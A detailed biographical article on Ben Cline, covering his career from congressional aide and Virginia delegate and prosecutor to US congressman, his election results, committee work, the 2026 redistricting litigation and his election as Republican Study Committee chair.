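# Ben Cline: Career from Virginia Prosecutor and State Delegate to Congress and the 2024 House AI Task Force

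## Congressional aide, prosecutor and state delegate, 1994 to 2018

Ben Cline is a Republican lawyer who has represented Virginia's 6th congressional district in the US House of Representatives since January 2019. The district covers Roanoke, Harrisonburg and most of the Shenandoah Valley, in the west of the state. Before taking office, he spent eight years as a congressional aide and sixteen in the Virginia House of Delegates, the 100-member lower house of the state legislature. For about six of his years as a delegate, he also worked as a local prosecutor. In 2024 he served on a bipartisan House task force on artificial intelligence.

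### Bates College and Bob Goodlatte's office

Cline was born in Stillwater, Oklahoma, in 1972 and grew up in Lexington, Virginia, the son of an economics professor at Washington and Lee University. He graduated in 1994 from Bates College, a liberal arts college in Maine, with a double major in politics and Russian, according to the college's *Ben Cline ’94 wins U.S. House seat* (2018).

Cline found his first employer through the college, a story he told in Bates College's *Similar but different, Congressmen Ben Cline ’94 and Jared Golden ’11* (2019). He told alumni that year that his "Bates network was one guy," Bob Goodlatte, a Republican who had graduated from Bates in 1974. In 1992 Cline's mother mailed him a newspaper clipping reporting that Goodlatte had won the House seat for Cline's home district. Goodlatte returned to campus two years later for his 20th reunion, and Cline joined the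 student team that looked after his class. In his note of introduction to the returning alumni, Cline mentioned that he wanted to work on Capitol Hill. He met Goodlatte that weekend and later sent a résumé to Washington. The aide who answered Goodlatte's mail had just decided to leave, and Cline got an interview.

Cline started as a legislative correspondent, a junior congressional aide who drafts replies to constituents. He recalled in Roll Call's *Live in the ‘here and now,’ even in traffic court* (2019) that the job paid $20,000 a year, so he lived in a group house and ate at free receptions. He spent all eight of his years as a staffer with Goodlatte and was promoted roughly every two years, first to legislative assistant, then to legislative director, a post he held by July 1999, and finally to chief of staff, the aide who runs the office.

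Cline told Roll Call that Goodlatte's office "focused on a lot of internet issues that were very bipartisan" when he worked there. He dealt with aides to three Democrats, Jerrold Nadler, Zoe Lofgren and Sheila Jackson Lee, who later became his colleagues on the House Judiciary Committee. This is the earliest sign of technology policy work in his career. The account relies on his memory some two decades later, and he named no bill, so it is hard to judge how substantial the work was.

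### The 2002 special election

Cline's chance at elected office came from a scandal involving S. Vance Wilkins Jr., the speaker of the House of Delegates and member for the 24th District, which included Lexington. In June 2002 Wilkins resigned as speaker after admitting that he had paid at least $100,000 to a woman who accused him of sexual harassment. Lewis reported in the Associated Press story *Virginia House speaker Wilkins resigns in wake of sex scandal* that Wilkins had served 24 years in the House and had not yet decided whether to give up his seat. By mid-July he had decided to leave it, according to the headline of The Washington Post's *Wilkins Says He Will Leave Va. House Seat* (2002).

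Virginia's General Assembly consists of the House of Delegates, whose members serve two-year terms, and a 40-member Senate. The governor may not fill vacancies in either house by appointment and must order a special election if a seat becomes vacant while the Assembly is out of session, according to Virginia Places' *Replacing Members of the General Assembly*. The election for Wilkins's seat was held on November 5, 2002.

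Cline, the Republican, faced Democrat Mimi Elrod, who had beaten Rodney Taylor for her party's nomination by 55% to 45%, according to Virginia Public Access Project's *2002 House of Delegates*. Cline won by 10,176 votes to 7,538, or 57.4% to 42.5%. He led in four of the district's five localities (Amherst, Augusta and Rockbridge counties and the city of Buena Vista) but lost his hometown of Lexington by 969 votes to 770, according to Virginia Department of Elections' *2002 House of Delegates General Election*.

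That was a real contest by the district's standards, since Wilkins had faced no opponent on the ballot in 1999 or 2001. It was also expensive. The Virginia Public Access Project, a nonprofit that tracks money in state politics, lists Cline's spending as $183,346, while Kromkowski's *The Virginia Elections and State Elected Officials Database Project* lists it as $150,904. Both list Elrod's as $129,336.

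He took office on November 26, 2002, finished Wilkins's term and then won eight terms of his own. The results and spending below come from the Virginia Public Access Project's *House of Delegates District 24*.

| Election | Opponent on the ballot | Cline's share | Cline spent | Opponent spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (special) | Mimi Elrod, Democrat | 57.4% | $183,346 | $129,336 |
| 2003 | Eric Sheffield, independent | 69.2% | $34,969 | $13,146 |
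| 2005 | Richard David Cox, Democrat | 61.2% | $96,592 | $124,245 |
| 2007 | none | 98.3% | $59,852 | – |
| 2009 | Jeff Price, Democrat | 70.9% | $148,109 | $20,293 |
| 2011 | none | 97.5% | $106,322 | – |
| 2013 | none | 91.9% | $106,817 | – |
| 2015 | Ellen Arthur, Democrat | 71.0% | $155,372 | $47,195 |
| 2017 | John Winfrey, independent | 71.9% | $125,815 | $13,584 |

Only Cox, in 2005, spent more than Cline did, and no opponent after Elrod reached 40%. From 2007 on the seat was safe.

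### Business, law school and the prosecutor's office

The General Assembly meets for a few weeks each winter, and most of its members keep another occupation. Cline had several, of which the first is the least certain. Biographical accounts say that from 2002 to 2007 he was president of a company that helped rural internet and technology businesses with sales and marketing. Some call it NDS Corporation and others New Dominion Solutions. The initials match, so these are probably two names for one company, but solid evidence about its size, clients or results is lacking. The clerk of the House of Delegates lists his occupation only as attorney, and Bates College's account omits the company, moving from his work in Goodlatte's office to his law degree and state service. The company would be his only job in the technology business, but it deserves little weight without better evidence.

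Cline earned his law degree from the University of Richmond in 2007, according to the Virginia House of Delegates clerk's official biography, *Benjamin Lee "Ben" Cline*, so he was already a legislator while he studied law. A photo caption on the 2019 Bates article gives his law school as Washington and Lee, which appears to be a mistake.

From 2007 to 2013 Cline was an assistant commonwealth's attorney for Rockingham County and the city of Harrisonburg. A commonwealth's attorney is the elected chief prosecutor of a Virginia county or city. Unelected assistants carry much of the daily caseload, weighing the evidence police bring, negotiating pleas and arguing the state's case in court. Cline told Roll Call that he handled juvenile and domestic relations cases in the lower courts. Virginia has a separate court for these cases, which include offenses by and against children and violence within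 families.

He worked as a prosecutor while serving as a delegate and sitting on the House Courts of Justice Committee, which considers changes to criminal law, so he was helping to write some of the law he enforced. Rockingham County and Harrisonburg lay outside his legislative district, and most of the people he prosecuted were not his constituents.

Cline left the prosecutor's office in 2013 and opened a law practice, according to his congressional office. The practice had offices in Lexington, Amherst and Harrisonburg, according to POPVOX, a site that profiles members of Congress. Much of his early work was defending drivers charged with speeding and other traffic offenses.

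### Committees, caucus and bills

A bill in the House of Delegates goes first to a standing committee and often then to a small subcommittee. Most bills that fail do so at this stage, without a vote of the full House, so committee seats are a fair guide to where a delegate has influence. In 2003, Cline started on Militia, Police and Public Safety; Agriculture, Chesapeake and Natural Resources; and Counties, Cities and Towns. He gained a seat on Finance in 2005. Courts of Justice replaced Counties, Cities and Towns in 2006, and Commerce and Labor replaced Agriculture in 2008. According to his Virginia House of Delegates biography, he then kept the same four assignments until he left, and was vice chair of Finance in 2016 and 2017. None of the committees dealt chiefly with technology.

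He was also House co-chair of the legislature's Conservative Caucus, a voluntary group of members with no formal power over bills. Mark Obenshain, a Republican state senator, led it on the Senate side.

Several of his bills dealt with state administration. In 2006, while he sat on the natural resources committee, he won passage of HB1130 and HB1131, which changed how the Department of Game and Inland Fisheries, the agency then responsible for hunting, fishing and boating, was administered. HB2285, which passed in 2009, created a searchable public database of state agency spending. That year he also attacked the Virginia Lottery for committing more than $1 million to put the likenesses of Howie Mandel and Donald Trump on its tickets.

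Cline introduced HB873 in 2010 after a local dispute over the state's closure of the Natural Bridge Juvenile Correctional Center, its last center solely for nonviolent young offenders. He had opposed the closure and publicized a petition with more than 1,700 signatures. The bill would have required the Department of Juvenile Justice to keep at least one such facility open. Cline was prosecuting juvenile cases at the time, and the bill suggests that he was not simply a law-and-order legislator.

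Cline consistently opposed abortion. In 2007 he introduced HB2456, which would have required doctors to tell women seeking an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy about the option of anesthesia for the fetus, and to provide it if they asked. He introduced similar bills in 2008 (HB1556) and 2009 (HB2634), which suggests that the earlier versions had not become law.

### The dispute over restraining pregnant inmates

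The best-documented episode of Cline's time as a state delegate concerns an effort by Patrick Hope, a Democratic delegate from Arlington, to stop Virginia's jails and prisons from shackling women during childbirth. Hope's first bill failed in 2011 in the Militia, Police and Public Safety Committee, on which Cline sat. Hope said in ARLnow's *Bill to Unshackle Pregnant Inmates Fails, But Policy Change Possible* (2011) that the committee's Republican chairwoman, Beverly Sherwood, planned instead to ask the state Department of Corrections to reconsider its policy.

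The department later strengthened its protections, according to the American Civil Liberties Union of Virginia. But its policy applied only to state prisons. Local and regional jails made their own rules, which varied.

Hope tried again in January 2012 with HB836, which would have covered state, regional, local and juvenile facilities. According to LegiScan's *VA HB836* (2012), the bill would have barred restraints on a pregnant prisoner during labor, delivery, recovery and the trip to a medical facility. The head of the facility could still have ordered them after finding a compelling reason to believe that she might seriously harm herself or others, might flee, or could not reasonably be controlled by other means. Staff would have had to use the least restrictive restraints necessary on any inmate in her second or third trimester.

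*Jails Can Shackle Inmates Giving Birth* (Budryk, 2012) reports that the ACLU lobbied for the bill alongside the Family Foundation of Virginia, a conservative group that saw it as protection for the unborn child. Two of the bill's three sponsors were Republicans. Supporters argued that shackles make a pregnant woman more likely to fall and less able to catch herself, and that no state with limits on shackling had documented a woman in labor escaping or hurting anyone.

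A subcommittee nevertheless recommended by voice vote on February 9 that the House set HB836 aside, and the bill died in the full committee five days later. A voice vote doesn't record how each member voted, so the bill's history doesn't show what part, if any, Cline had in defeating it.

The debate then moved to the state Board of Corrections, which sets standards for local jails and had given notice in January that it would write a rule on the subject. Cline backed this approach. The sheriffs were the main party negotiating with Hope's coalition, and a statement by the Virginia Sheriffs’ Association (2012) listed Cline with them among those who favored "the use of restraints for pregnant prisoners" for public safety reasons. It listed Hope among the opponents, along with the ACLU, the Family Foundation and several church groups.

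The board unanimously approved a draft on November 14, 2012, and both delegates welcomed it. In a statement that the ACLU of Virginia published, Cline called the result a balanced compromise and said, "No inmate should be unnecessarily restrained." The coalition thanked him for attending an earlier board meeting and supporting the rule, and the sheriffs thanked him too. Praise from both groups suggests that he helped bring them together, although neither statement describes what he proposed or whom he persuaded. Hope had done more to start the process, and the coalition credited his legislation with prompting the talks.

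The rule resembled the bill in its main point. The proposed text, in Virginia Register of Regulations' *Minimum Standards for Jails and Lockups* (2013), worked as follows:

- On trips outside the jail, staff could handcuff a pregnant inmate only in front, and could never use waist chains.
- During labor and delivery they could use no restraints at all, unless they judged that this particular woman might flee or endanger someone, or that the circumstances created a serious security risk.
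- If they did restrain her, they had to remove the restraints at once when a doctor or nurse treating her asked for this because of a threat to her life or health, or the child's.
- Staff who used more than the standard restraints had to report their reasons to a supervisor by the end of the shift.

The biggest difference was that HB836 would have written the limits into state law for every kind of correctional facility, while the rule applied to 68 jails and lockups. A later board could also amend the rule without a vote of the legislature.

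The two sides still disagreed about public access to records. The reports went to supervisors, and the coalition complained that the board had left out a strong requirement to tell the public how often jails used the exceptions. Hope had pressed for access to this information since learning of a 22-year-old inmate who alleged in a lawsuit that a regional jail had shackled her during labor in 2010. Connection Newspapers' *Shackled and Secret* quoted Beth Arthur, the Arlington sheriff who led the sheriffs' association, objecting that disclosure would put jails' security "out there for all to see."

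It is also unclear how much the rule changed practice inside the jails. The Department of Corrections told state budget analysts that jails already followed the proposed procedures, so the analysts expected no significant costs or benefits. Advocates had collected accounts from women in three Northern Virginia detention centers who described being restrained during pregnancy, labor and recovery. If those accounts were typical, the department overstated compliance. The rule at least gave inmates and their lawyers a common standard to cite.

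The board gave its final approval in November 2013, and Augusta Free Press' *Use of restraints on pregnant inmates limited by new rules* later reported that the regulations were in force in all Virginia jails. HB836 itself never became law. When the state eventually passed legislation on the subject, Dogwood, a Virginia news site, looked back on the bill and wrote that jails had no protections until then, which overlooks the rule Cline supported.

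### A committee chair for one session

Cline became chairman of the Militia, Police and Public Safety Committee at the start of 2018, after fifteen years as a member. The committee handled gun bills as well as jails, and guns were the reason given for choosing him. Ralph Northam, a Democrat, was about to become governor, and Democrats in the House had made gun control a priority. In *Ben Cline appointed chairman of House Militia, Police and Public Safety Committee*, Graham quoted the new Republican speaker, Kirk Cox, calling the committee "the last line of defense" for believers in Second Amendment rights. Cline promised to stop the Democrats' bills.

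In 2012 Cline advanced legislation that ended the fingerprint requirement for concealed handgun permits. Another of his gun bills, HB962, passed the Assembly in 2014 and was the first bill vetoed by Governor Terry McAuliffe, Northam's Democratic predecessor. For the 2018 session, Cline planned to reintroduce a bill to let Virginians carry a handgun without a permit.

He held the chair for that one session. Goodlatte had decided to retire from Congress, and Cline won his former employer's seat in November. He left the House of Delegates on December 18, 2018, the day voters in the 24th District elected another Republican, Ronnie Campbell, to replace him.

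## The 2018 election to Congress and the re-elections since

News appeared on November 9, 2017, that Bob Goodlatte would retire from Congress at the end of his thirteenth term and that Ben Cline, his former chief of staff, was running for the seat. Cline had won his last term as a delegate two days earlier.

### A safely Republican district

The 6th District has not backed a Democrat for president since Lyndon Johnson in 1964, and two of its counties, Highland and Shenandoah, last did so in 1932. It was one of the first parts of Virginia to turn Republican, because conservative Democrats there began voting Republican in national elections as early as the 1930s. Republicans have held the House seat since 1953, except for the decade before Goodlatte, when Democrat Jim Olin held it. In 2016, Donald Trump won 60% of the district's vote and Goodlatte won 66.6%.

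The Republican nominee in 2018 could therefore expect to win in November. District Republicans chose the nominee at a convention, where party delegates vote in place of the wider primary electorate. A convention usually draws far fewer people than a primary, so it favors a candidate who can get committed supporters to attend. It also gives power to the local committee that writes the rules.

### The May 2018 convention

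Eight candidates sought the Republican nomination. Cline's main rival was Cynthia Dunbar, who represented Virginia on the Republican National Committee, the party's governing body. Another candidate was Chaz Haywood, the clerk of court in Rockingham County, where Cline had worked as a prosecutor.

The fight began when leaders of the 6th District Republican Committee, which ran the convention, tried to set a rule that whoever had the most votes on the first ballot would win, even without a majority. With eight names on the ballot, a candidate could in theory have won with little more than an eighth of the vote.

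Cline's supporters saw the rule as a way to help Dunbar, who they thought could not win a majority. They had grounds for suspicion, since the committee's vice chairman, Matthew Tederick, and several other members were on Dunbar's campaign payroll. By one account, the chairman, Scott Sayre, told the other candidates that their main goal had to be defeating Cline.

There were still ordinary reasons for such a rule. Virginia decides its primaries and general elections by plurality, so the rule would have treated the convention like any other election in the state. It would also have spared party members repeated rounds of voting at the end of a long day. Some people leave between ballots, so those able to stay can decide the last round. These arguments are fair, but they would have carried more weight if the committee's members had not worked for one of the candidates.

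Opponents took the matter to the State Central Committee, which governs the Republican Party of Virginia. The committee overturned the rule, so the nominee would need a majority.

The convention met on May 19. Haywood dropped out that day and endorsed Cline, too late to take his name off the ballot. Cline won on the first ballot with 52.62% to Dunbar's 39.15%. Douglas Wright came third with 3.63%, and the other five candidates, including Haywood with 0.06%, shared the remaining 4.60%.

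By those figures, Cline won a majority, so the plurality rule would not have affected the result. Dunbar and the six minor candidates together received 47.38% of the vote.

The result might have been different if Haywood had stayed in the race. If all his votes had come from Cline, a Haywood share between about 2.6% and 13.5% of the total would have left Cline without a majority but still in the lead. The plurality rule would then have helped Cline by giving him the nomination without a second ballot. Dunbar would have led only if Haywood had taken more than about 13.5%. That can't be ruled out, because the number of supporters Haywood had before he withdrew is unknown, but the rule was less certain to help Dunbar's side than the quarrel over it suggests.

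### The 2018 general election

Cline's Democratic opponent was Jennifer Lewis. He campaigned as a fiscal conservative who opposed abortion and would protect gun rights. He also emphasized his record in Richmond, saying on his website that he had opposed a tax increase, helped cut the budget of a "bloated bureaucracy" and sponsored a bill to ban sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration authorities.

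Cline won on November 6 by 167,957 votes to 113,133, or 59.7% to 40.2%, and carried 15 of the district's 19 cities and counties. His share was smaller than any Goodlatte had won in the previous two decades. Goodlatte's lowest was 61.6% in 2008, like 2018 a bad year for Republicans nationally.

### Three easy re-elections

| Year | Democratic opponent | Cline's votes | Opponent's votes | Cline's share | Opponent's share |
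|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Nicholas Betts | 246,606 | 134,729 | 64.6% | 35.3% |
| 2022 | Jennifer Lewis | 173,352 | 95,410 | 64.4% | 35.4% |
| 2024 | Ken Mitchell | 256,933 | 141,612 | 63.1% | 34.8% |

Cline's lead stayed between 28 and 30 points in all three re-election races, although the district's boundaries changed before the 2022 race. Lewis did almost five points worse in 2022 than in 2018. This may be partly because midterm elections tend to go against the president's party, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president in 2022. An independent, Robby Wells, took 2.0% in 2024.

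### The 2026 redistricting fight

The greatest threat to Cline's seat was an attempt to redraw his district. States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 Trump urged Republican-controlled states to do so early, which started what PBS's *Supreme Court rejects bid to restore Virginia congressional map favoring Democrats* (2026) calls a mid-decade redistricting competition. Democrats controlled Virginia's legislature and decided to respond by redrawing the state's map in their own favor.

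To replace Virginia's congressional map before the November 2026 election, Democrats first had to amend the state constitution. In 2020, voters had given the job of drawing districts to a bipartisan commission, with the Supreme Court of Virginia to take over if the commission failed. The commission deadlocked in 2021, and the court imposed its own map, under which Democrats held six seats and Republicans five. The Democrats' amendment would have let the General Assembly replace that map with one that they expected to split 10 to 1 in their favor. Justice Kelsey (2026) wrote in *Scott v. McDougle* that the party that had won about 47% of Virginia's votes in the last congressional election would then have held 9% of the state's seats.

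Only one of the state's five Republican members could expect to keep a seat under such a map, and Cline was unlikely to be the one. He spent money to defeat the amendment, according to Graham (2026) in *Democrats gain two seats in Virginia congressional races, to get to 8-3*, an article for the Augusta Free Press, a site openly hostile to Cline. The amount is unclear because the $1,058,317 his campaign had spent by mid-July isn't broken down between the referendum and his own race.

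Graham also wrongly credits Cline's money with defeating the referendum. Voters approved the amendment on April 21 by 1,604,276 to 1,499,393, or 51.7% to 48.3%, but it failed in court.

The case depended on the timing of the amendment's first passage. Virginia's legislature must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election for the House of Delegates in between, before the public votes on it. This lets voters elect delegates who share their view of the proposal. The Senate completed the first passage on October 31, 2025, on a party-line vote, and both houses approved the amendment again in January (WHRO, 2026). Election Day was November 4, four days after the first passage. But early voting had opened on September 19, and more than 1.3 million people, about 40% of all voters in the election, had voted before the legislature acted.

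A trial judge in Tazewell County ruled against the amendment on January 27 in *McDougle v. Nardo*. The judge found that the October vote broke the rules of the special session in which it took place and came during the 2025 election instead of before it (Levitt, 2026). The state supreme court let the referendum go ahead while it considered the case.

On May 8 the court upheld the ruling by four votes to three, relying only on the second ground. The state's lawyers had argued that "general election" in the constitution means Election Day alone. Kelsey, writing for the majority, held that an election covers the whole period when citizens cast ballots, so no election had come between the legislature's two votes. Of the 63 amendments put on the ballot since 1971, the state could not name any that the legislature had first passed after voting began.

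Chief Justice Powell and two colleagues dissented. They pointed out that the constitution has voters elect delegates on a fixed Tuesday in November, and argued that the majority had stretched the plain meaning of "election." They also warned that the majority's reading would cause problems with other clauses. For example, the constitution protects voters from having to attend court "during the time of holding any election," so if an election lasts 45 days, the courts might have to sit nearly idle for more than a quarter of the year. The majority replied that the word's meaning depends on context, and that the court-attendance clause might protect only a voter's chance to reach the polls.

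The dissenters' reading has the advantage of a clear date, but the majority's fits the purpose of the rule better, because people who had already voted could not take the amendment into account when choosing a delegate. The majority described the dispute as entirely procedural, and neither side was deciding whether the new map was fair.

The court ruled only after three million people had voted, as the state had asked. The state cited a 1912 precedent that bars judges from stopping an amendment before the public votes on it. The court also gave no weight to the margin, so although Cline's spending may have narrowed it, a wider one would not have saved the amendment.

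On May 15, the US Supreme Court refused to restore the new map. The Virginia Department of Elections lists the April vote as void and says the results will remain unofficial. Cline ran for re-election in the district he already represented.

### The 2026 race against Beth Macy

Cline's Democratic opponent was Beth Macy, a Roanoke journalist best known for *Dopesick*, a book about the opioid crisis. She was the best-funded challenger he had faced in the district. By the end of September she had raised $2.63 million to his $1.86 million and spent $2.11 million to his $1.49 million. Barack Obama endorsed her, and Trump endorsed Cline.

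Forecasters still rated the seat safe. A poll by the Republican firm co/efficient at the end of September put Cline ahead 59% to 29%, with 12% undecided. The Democrats' House campaign committee thought the seat was more winnable and added the district to its target list on October 2.

WMRA's *Cline defeats Macy in Virginia's 6th District* (2026) reported that Cline won on November 3. He received 177,180 votes to Macy's 144,195, or 55.0% to 44.8%. Weeks later, the state still listed its November results as unofficial, so the totals could change slightly, but Cline's lead of almost 33,000 votes is too large for that to change the winner. It was the closest of his five congressional races. Macy's share was almost 16 points higher than in the September poll, a larger gain than undecided voters alone could explain.

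Most of Cline's decline matched the national shift away from Republicans. His share of the vote fell by 8.1 points from 2024, while the Republican share of the House vote across Virginia fell by 8.2. Within the district, he also ran about two points ahead of the Republican candidate for the US Senate. Macy's money and name may have helped her, since her share was ten points higher than Mitchell's in 2024, while the Democratic share statewide rose by 7.5. Some of that difference is probably because no independent was on the ballot.

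Other Virginia Republicans had less room to lose votes:

- **1st District:** Rob Wittman, in office since 2007, lost to Shannon Taylor by 212,154 votes to 200,047. No Democrat had won the seat since 1974.
- **2nd District:** Jen Kiggans lost to Elaine Luria, the former congresswoman she had unseated in 2022, as the headline of Henrico Citizen's *Warner wins fourth term, Luria ousts Kiggans in VA-02* records.
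- **5th District:** John McGuire, whose district borders Cline's, held on by fewer than 6,000 votes.

Democrats won eight of Virginia's 11 seats, two fewer than they had hoped for under the map the court struck down. Wittman's share fell by 7.9 points, slightly less than Cline's, but he lost because he had started from 56.3%, compared with Cline's 63.1%.

Virginia Republicans stood by Trump after the party's losses, while Republicans in other states broke with him (Beyer, 2026, *Virginia Republicans stand by the president*). Cline is due to begin his fifth term in January 2027 in the House minority, and to take over as chairman of the Republican Study Committee, a caucus of conservative House Republicans.

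## Committees and caucuses in the US House

Cline was elected to the House in 2018, when Democrats won the majority, so he began his first term in the minority. Since then he has worked through official House committees and unofficial caucuses.

Committees screen bills before the full House votes, as they do in Virginia's legislature. Members get their committee seats at the start of each two-year Congress. A steering committee in each party recommends names, the party's members approve them, and the House votes on the lists. The majority party holds most of the seats and chairs every committee. Like the conservative caucus Cline had co-chaired in Virginia, caucuses in Congress can't advance a bill themselves.

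### Judiciary, and Education and Labor

Cline started on the Judiciary Committee and the Education and Labor Committee. Judiciary handles federal criminal law, the courts, immigration, civil liberties, patents and copyright, work that suited a former prosecutor. Goodlatte had chaired it for his last six years in Congress. Education and Labor dealt with schools, student aid, wages, unions and workplace safety. Cline noted that his district had more than 20 colleges and universities.

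On January 29, 2019, he announced five subcommittee seats, listed in the Office of Congressman Ben Cline's *Cline Named to Education & Labor, Judiciary Subcommittees*:

- **Judiciary:** the Constitution, Civil Rights and Civil Liberties; Courts, Intellectual Property and the Internet; and Crime, Terrorism and Homeland Security.
- **Education and Labor:** Workforce Protection; and Higher Education and Workforce Investment.

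The seat on Courts, Intellectual Property and the Internet was the closest of these to technology policy, and Cline promised to stand up for "a free and open Internet." But the 2019 list covers only his first term. He left Judiciary in 2021 and returned in 2023, when he would have needed a new appointment to rejoin the subcommittee. The list doesn't show whether he sat there in 2023 and 2024, when the House formed its AI Task Force, or after Judiciary added artificial intelligence to the subcommittee's name in 2025.

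Cline's best-known work on the House Judiciary Committee concerned Donald Trump. In July 2019 he questioned Robert Mueller, the special counsel who had investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, about Mueller's reading of the law on obstruction of justice. That December the committee approved two articles of impeachment against Trump by 23 votes to 17. Cline and the other Republicans voted against both.

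In 2024 House Republicans impeached Alejandro Mayorkas, Joe Biden's secretary of homeland security, accusing him of refusing to enforce immigration law and of breaching the public's trust. Cline was one of 11 managers, the House members who act as prosecutors in a Senate trial. A photograph in The Hill's *August Pfluger elected Republican Study Committee chair* shows him returning from the Senate with the other managers on April 16. He never argued the case, because the Senate's Democratic majority dismissed the charges the next day. The charges had come from the Homeland Security Committee, so his role didn't depend on his Judiciary seat.

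### Appropriations and Budget

In 2021, Cline gave up both of his original committees for Appropriations and Budget. Appropriations writes the 12 annual bills that fund most federal agencies. A member can use it to raise or cut an agency's funding, or to bar the agency from spending money on a particular policy. The Appropriations seat gave Cline, who had campaigned on cutting government, a chance to work on the details of spending as well as the total.

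The Budget Committee drafts a yearly plan for total spending and revenue. The plan is not a law and provides no funding, but it can allow the use of reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending changes by a simple majority. House rules reserve some Budget seats for members of Appropriations, so Cline's seat on Appropriations probably helped him get one on Budget. Cline's office lists his committees as Judiciary, Appropriations and Budget, and does not list any subcommittees.

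In May 2025, four Republicans on the Budget Committee held up the reconciliation bill containing Trump's tax cuts because they wanted deeper spending cuts. Two days later, they let it through by voting "present." All four belonged to the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservatives. Cline, who also belongs to the caucus, was not among them.

### The Freedom Caucus and the Problem Solvers

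The invitation-only Freedom Caucus has about 30 members and doesn't publish a list of them, so the evidence for Cline's membership comes from the press. Bloomberg Government's *VA Hardliner to Lead Republican Study Committee Next Year* (2026) called him a member in January 2026. It is unclear when he joined.

The caucus gained much of its influence by defying Republican leaders when the party's majority was small. It helped remove Kevin McCarthy as speaker in 2023 (Rahman, 2026, *The GOP's right wing is entering a new era*). Cline was not among the eight Republicans who voted to remove him. That vote and the 2025 budget fight suggest that he shares the caucus's policy aims but is less willing than its best-known rebels to vote against his party's leaders.

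Cline has also belonged to the Problem Solvers Caucus, which brings together roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans to look for bills both parties can support. Under its rules, the caucus endorses a proposal only if three quarters of its members agree, including a majority from each party.

Although Cline was a member of the Problem Solvers Caucus, the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight found that his votes matched those of "far-right obstructionists" such as Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican. The site used an algorithm to group House members by how they voted.

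Votes are better evidence of how a legislator will act than caucus membership, which requires little of a member. The finding is therefore a good reason not to treat Cline as a centrist, but it is weaker evidence that he is an obstructionist. An algorithm of this kind can detect which members vote alike, but not why, and recorded votes leave out most of the negotiation before a bill reaches the floor. A member can hold views close to Greene's and still work with Democrats on a narrow subject, as Cline had done with Patrick Hope on the treatment of pregnant inmates.

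### The vote on the 2020 presidential election

Cline voted against certifying Biden's victory when Congress met on January 6, 2021, to count the electoral votes. "Certifying" is used loosely here, because the states had already certified their results. At the time, an objection from one representative and one senator was enough to make both houses debate a state's votes, which Congress could reject only if both houses agreed.

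Republicans forced votes on objections to the electoral votes from Arizona and Pennsylvania. A crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol during the Arizona debate, and members resumed that night and finished the count early the next morning. The House rejected the Arizona objection by 303 votes to 121 and the Pennsylvania objection by 282 to 138. Cline was among the 139 House Republicans who supported at least one objection.

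The two objections alone could not have changed the winner. Without Arizona's 11 electoral votes and Pennsylvania's 20, Biden's total would have fallen from 306 to 275, still above the 270 he needed. But the objectors asked Congress to throw out the votes of two states whose officials had certified the results and whose courts had heard and rejected challenges to them. Cline voted with most House Republicans, so the vote doesn't distinguish him within his party, but it is a reason not to read much into his membership of a bipartisan caucus.

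### Budget work for the Republican Study Committee

Cline has risen furthest in the Republican Study Committee (RSC), which a group of House Republicans founded in 1973. It had 190 members in January 2026 (The Ripon Society, *Pfluger and Cline Chart Republican Study Committee Priorities for 2026*, 2026), far more than the Freedom Caucus. Its members include centrists and moderates (Carney and Beavers, *Oil and gas champion wins key leadership role*, 2024), so membership alone reveals little about a Republican's views.

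By 2024 Cline led the RSC's budget task force, which prepares the caucus's alternative to the official budget. That year's plan would have raised the Social Security retirement age to 69 and cut the program's spending by $1.5 trillion over ten years, according to Graham's *Ben Cline defeated in bid to take control of Republican Study Committee*. The plan also proposed cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and to the Children's Health Insurance Program.

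Raising the retirement age reduces benefits even for people who stop work at the same age as before. The full retirement age is now 67 for anyone born in 1960 or later. If it rose to 69 and the current penalty for claiming early stayed in place, a person who claimed at 67 would receive about 13% less each month for life.

Supporters of a higher retirement age argue that Social Security pays out more than it collects and that people live longer than they did when Congress created it. Opponents reply that the change would hurt lower earners more, because they tend to die younger and often do physical work. They say Congress could instead tax high incomes more heavily, which the RSC has resisted. The RSC's plan had no legal force, but it is the clearest statement of what Cline's fiscal conservatism would mean in practice and is far more specific than his campaign promises.

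### From defeat to the chairmanship

Cline ran for chairman of the Republican Study Committee in November 2024 and lost, 80 votes to 57, to August Pfluger, a Texan who led the caucus's energy task force. Rob Wittman, a fellow Virginian, gave Cline's nominating speech. The Hill reported that Kevin Hern, the outgoing chairman, called both men "top-tier" candidates.

Pfluger emphasized elections more than budgets in his pitch to members. He wanted the political action committee linked to the RSC to raise more money, hire a full-time political director and help Republicans in vulnerable seats. Members vote in private, so it is hard to tell how much this influenced the outcome.

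The defeat did Cline little harm. On December 11 Pfluger appointed him vice chairman, a new post in the RSC, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Names Cline as First Vice Chair of Republican Study Committee* (2024). In January 2026 the two men together presented the caucus's agenda, which centered on the cost of living, to the Ripon Society, a Republican policy organization.

RSC bylaws limit a chairman to one term, so Pfluger could not run again. Cline announced his candidacy on January 22, 2026, ten months before the election, with Pfluger's endorsement. He said that a majority of the RSC's members already supported him, according to his office's *Rep. Cline Announces Bid For Chairman of Republican Study Committee*. Such early support would have discouraged rivals, though it isn't clear whether anyone ran against him.

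Cline won the election for chair in November, as Graham (2026) reported on the 19th in *Ben Cline elected chair of House Republican group that wants to cut Social Security*. He said he was "grateful for the support of my colleagues." His plans were mostly general. In January, while Republicans still controlled Congress, he had promised to "further rein in Washington's spending" and to build on the momentum of Trump's first year back in office.

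### Leading the caucus in the minority

The midterms limited what a chairman of the Republican Study Committee (RSC) can hope to do, because Democrats will choose which bills reach the House floor from January 2027 and have no reason to pick the RSC's. The caucus will probably be smaller too, since only 179 House Republicans voted in the November 10 election for party leader, fewer than the RSC had as members at the start of the year.

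It can still write an alternative budget, which would give Republicans a position to campaign on in 2028. It can also help protect Trump's vetoes. Congress needs two thirds of each house to override a veto, and Republicans will hold well over a third of the House, so Democrats would need a substantial number of Republicans there to defect. A chairman can make defections less likely, but he can't force his members to vote his way.

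Much of the job's value is access to the party's leaders. Zitver reports in *Ben Cline wants to be chair of the influential House Republican Study Committee* that past chairmen have had a seat at key leadership meetings. Cline should be well placed to use that access, since the new Republican leader, Jim Jordan, is a former RSC chairman who co-founded the Freedom Caucus and chaired Judiciary while Cline sat on it. Jordan beat Steve Scalise, another former RSC chairman, by 106 votes to 73.

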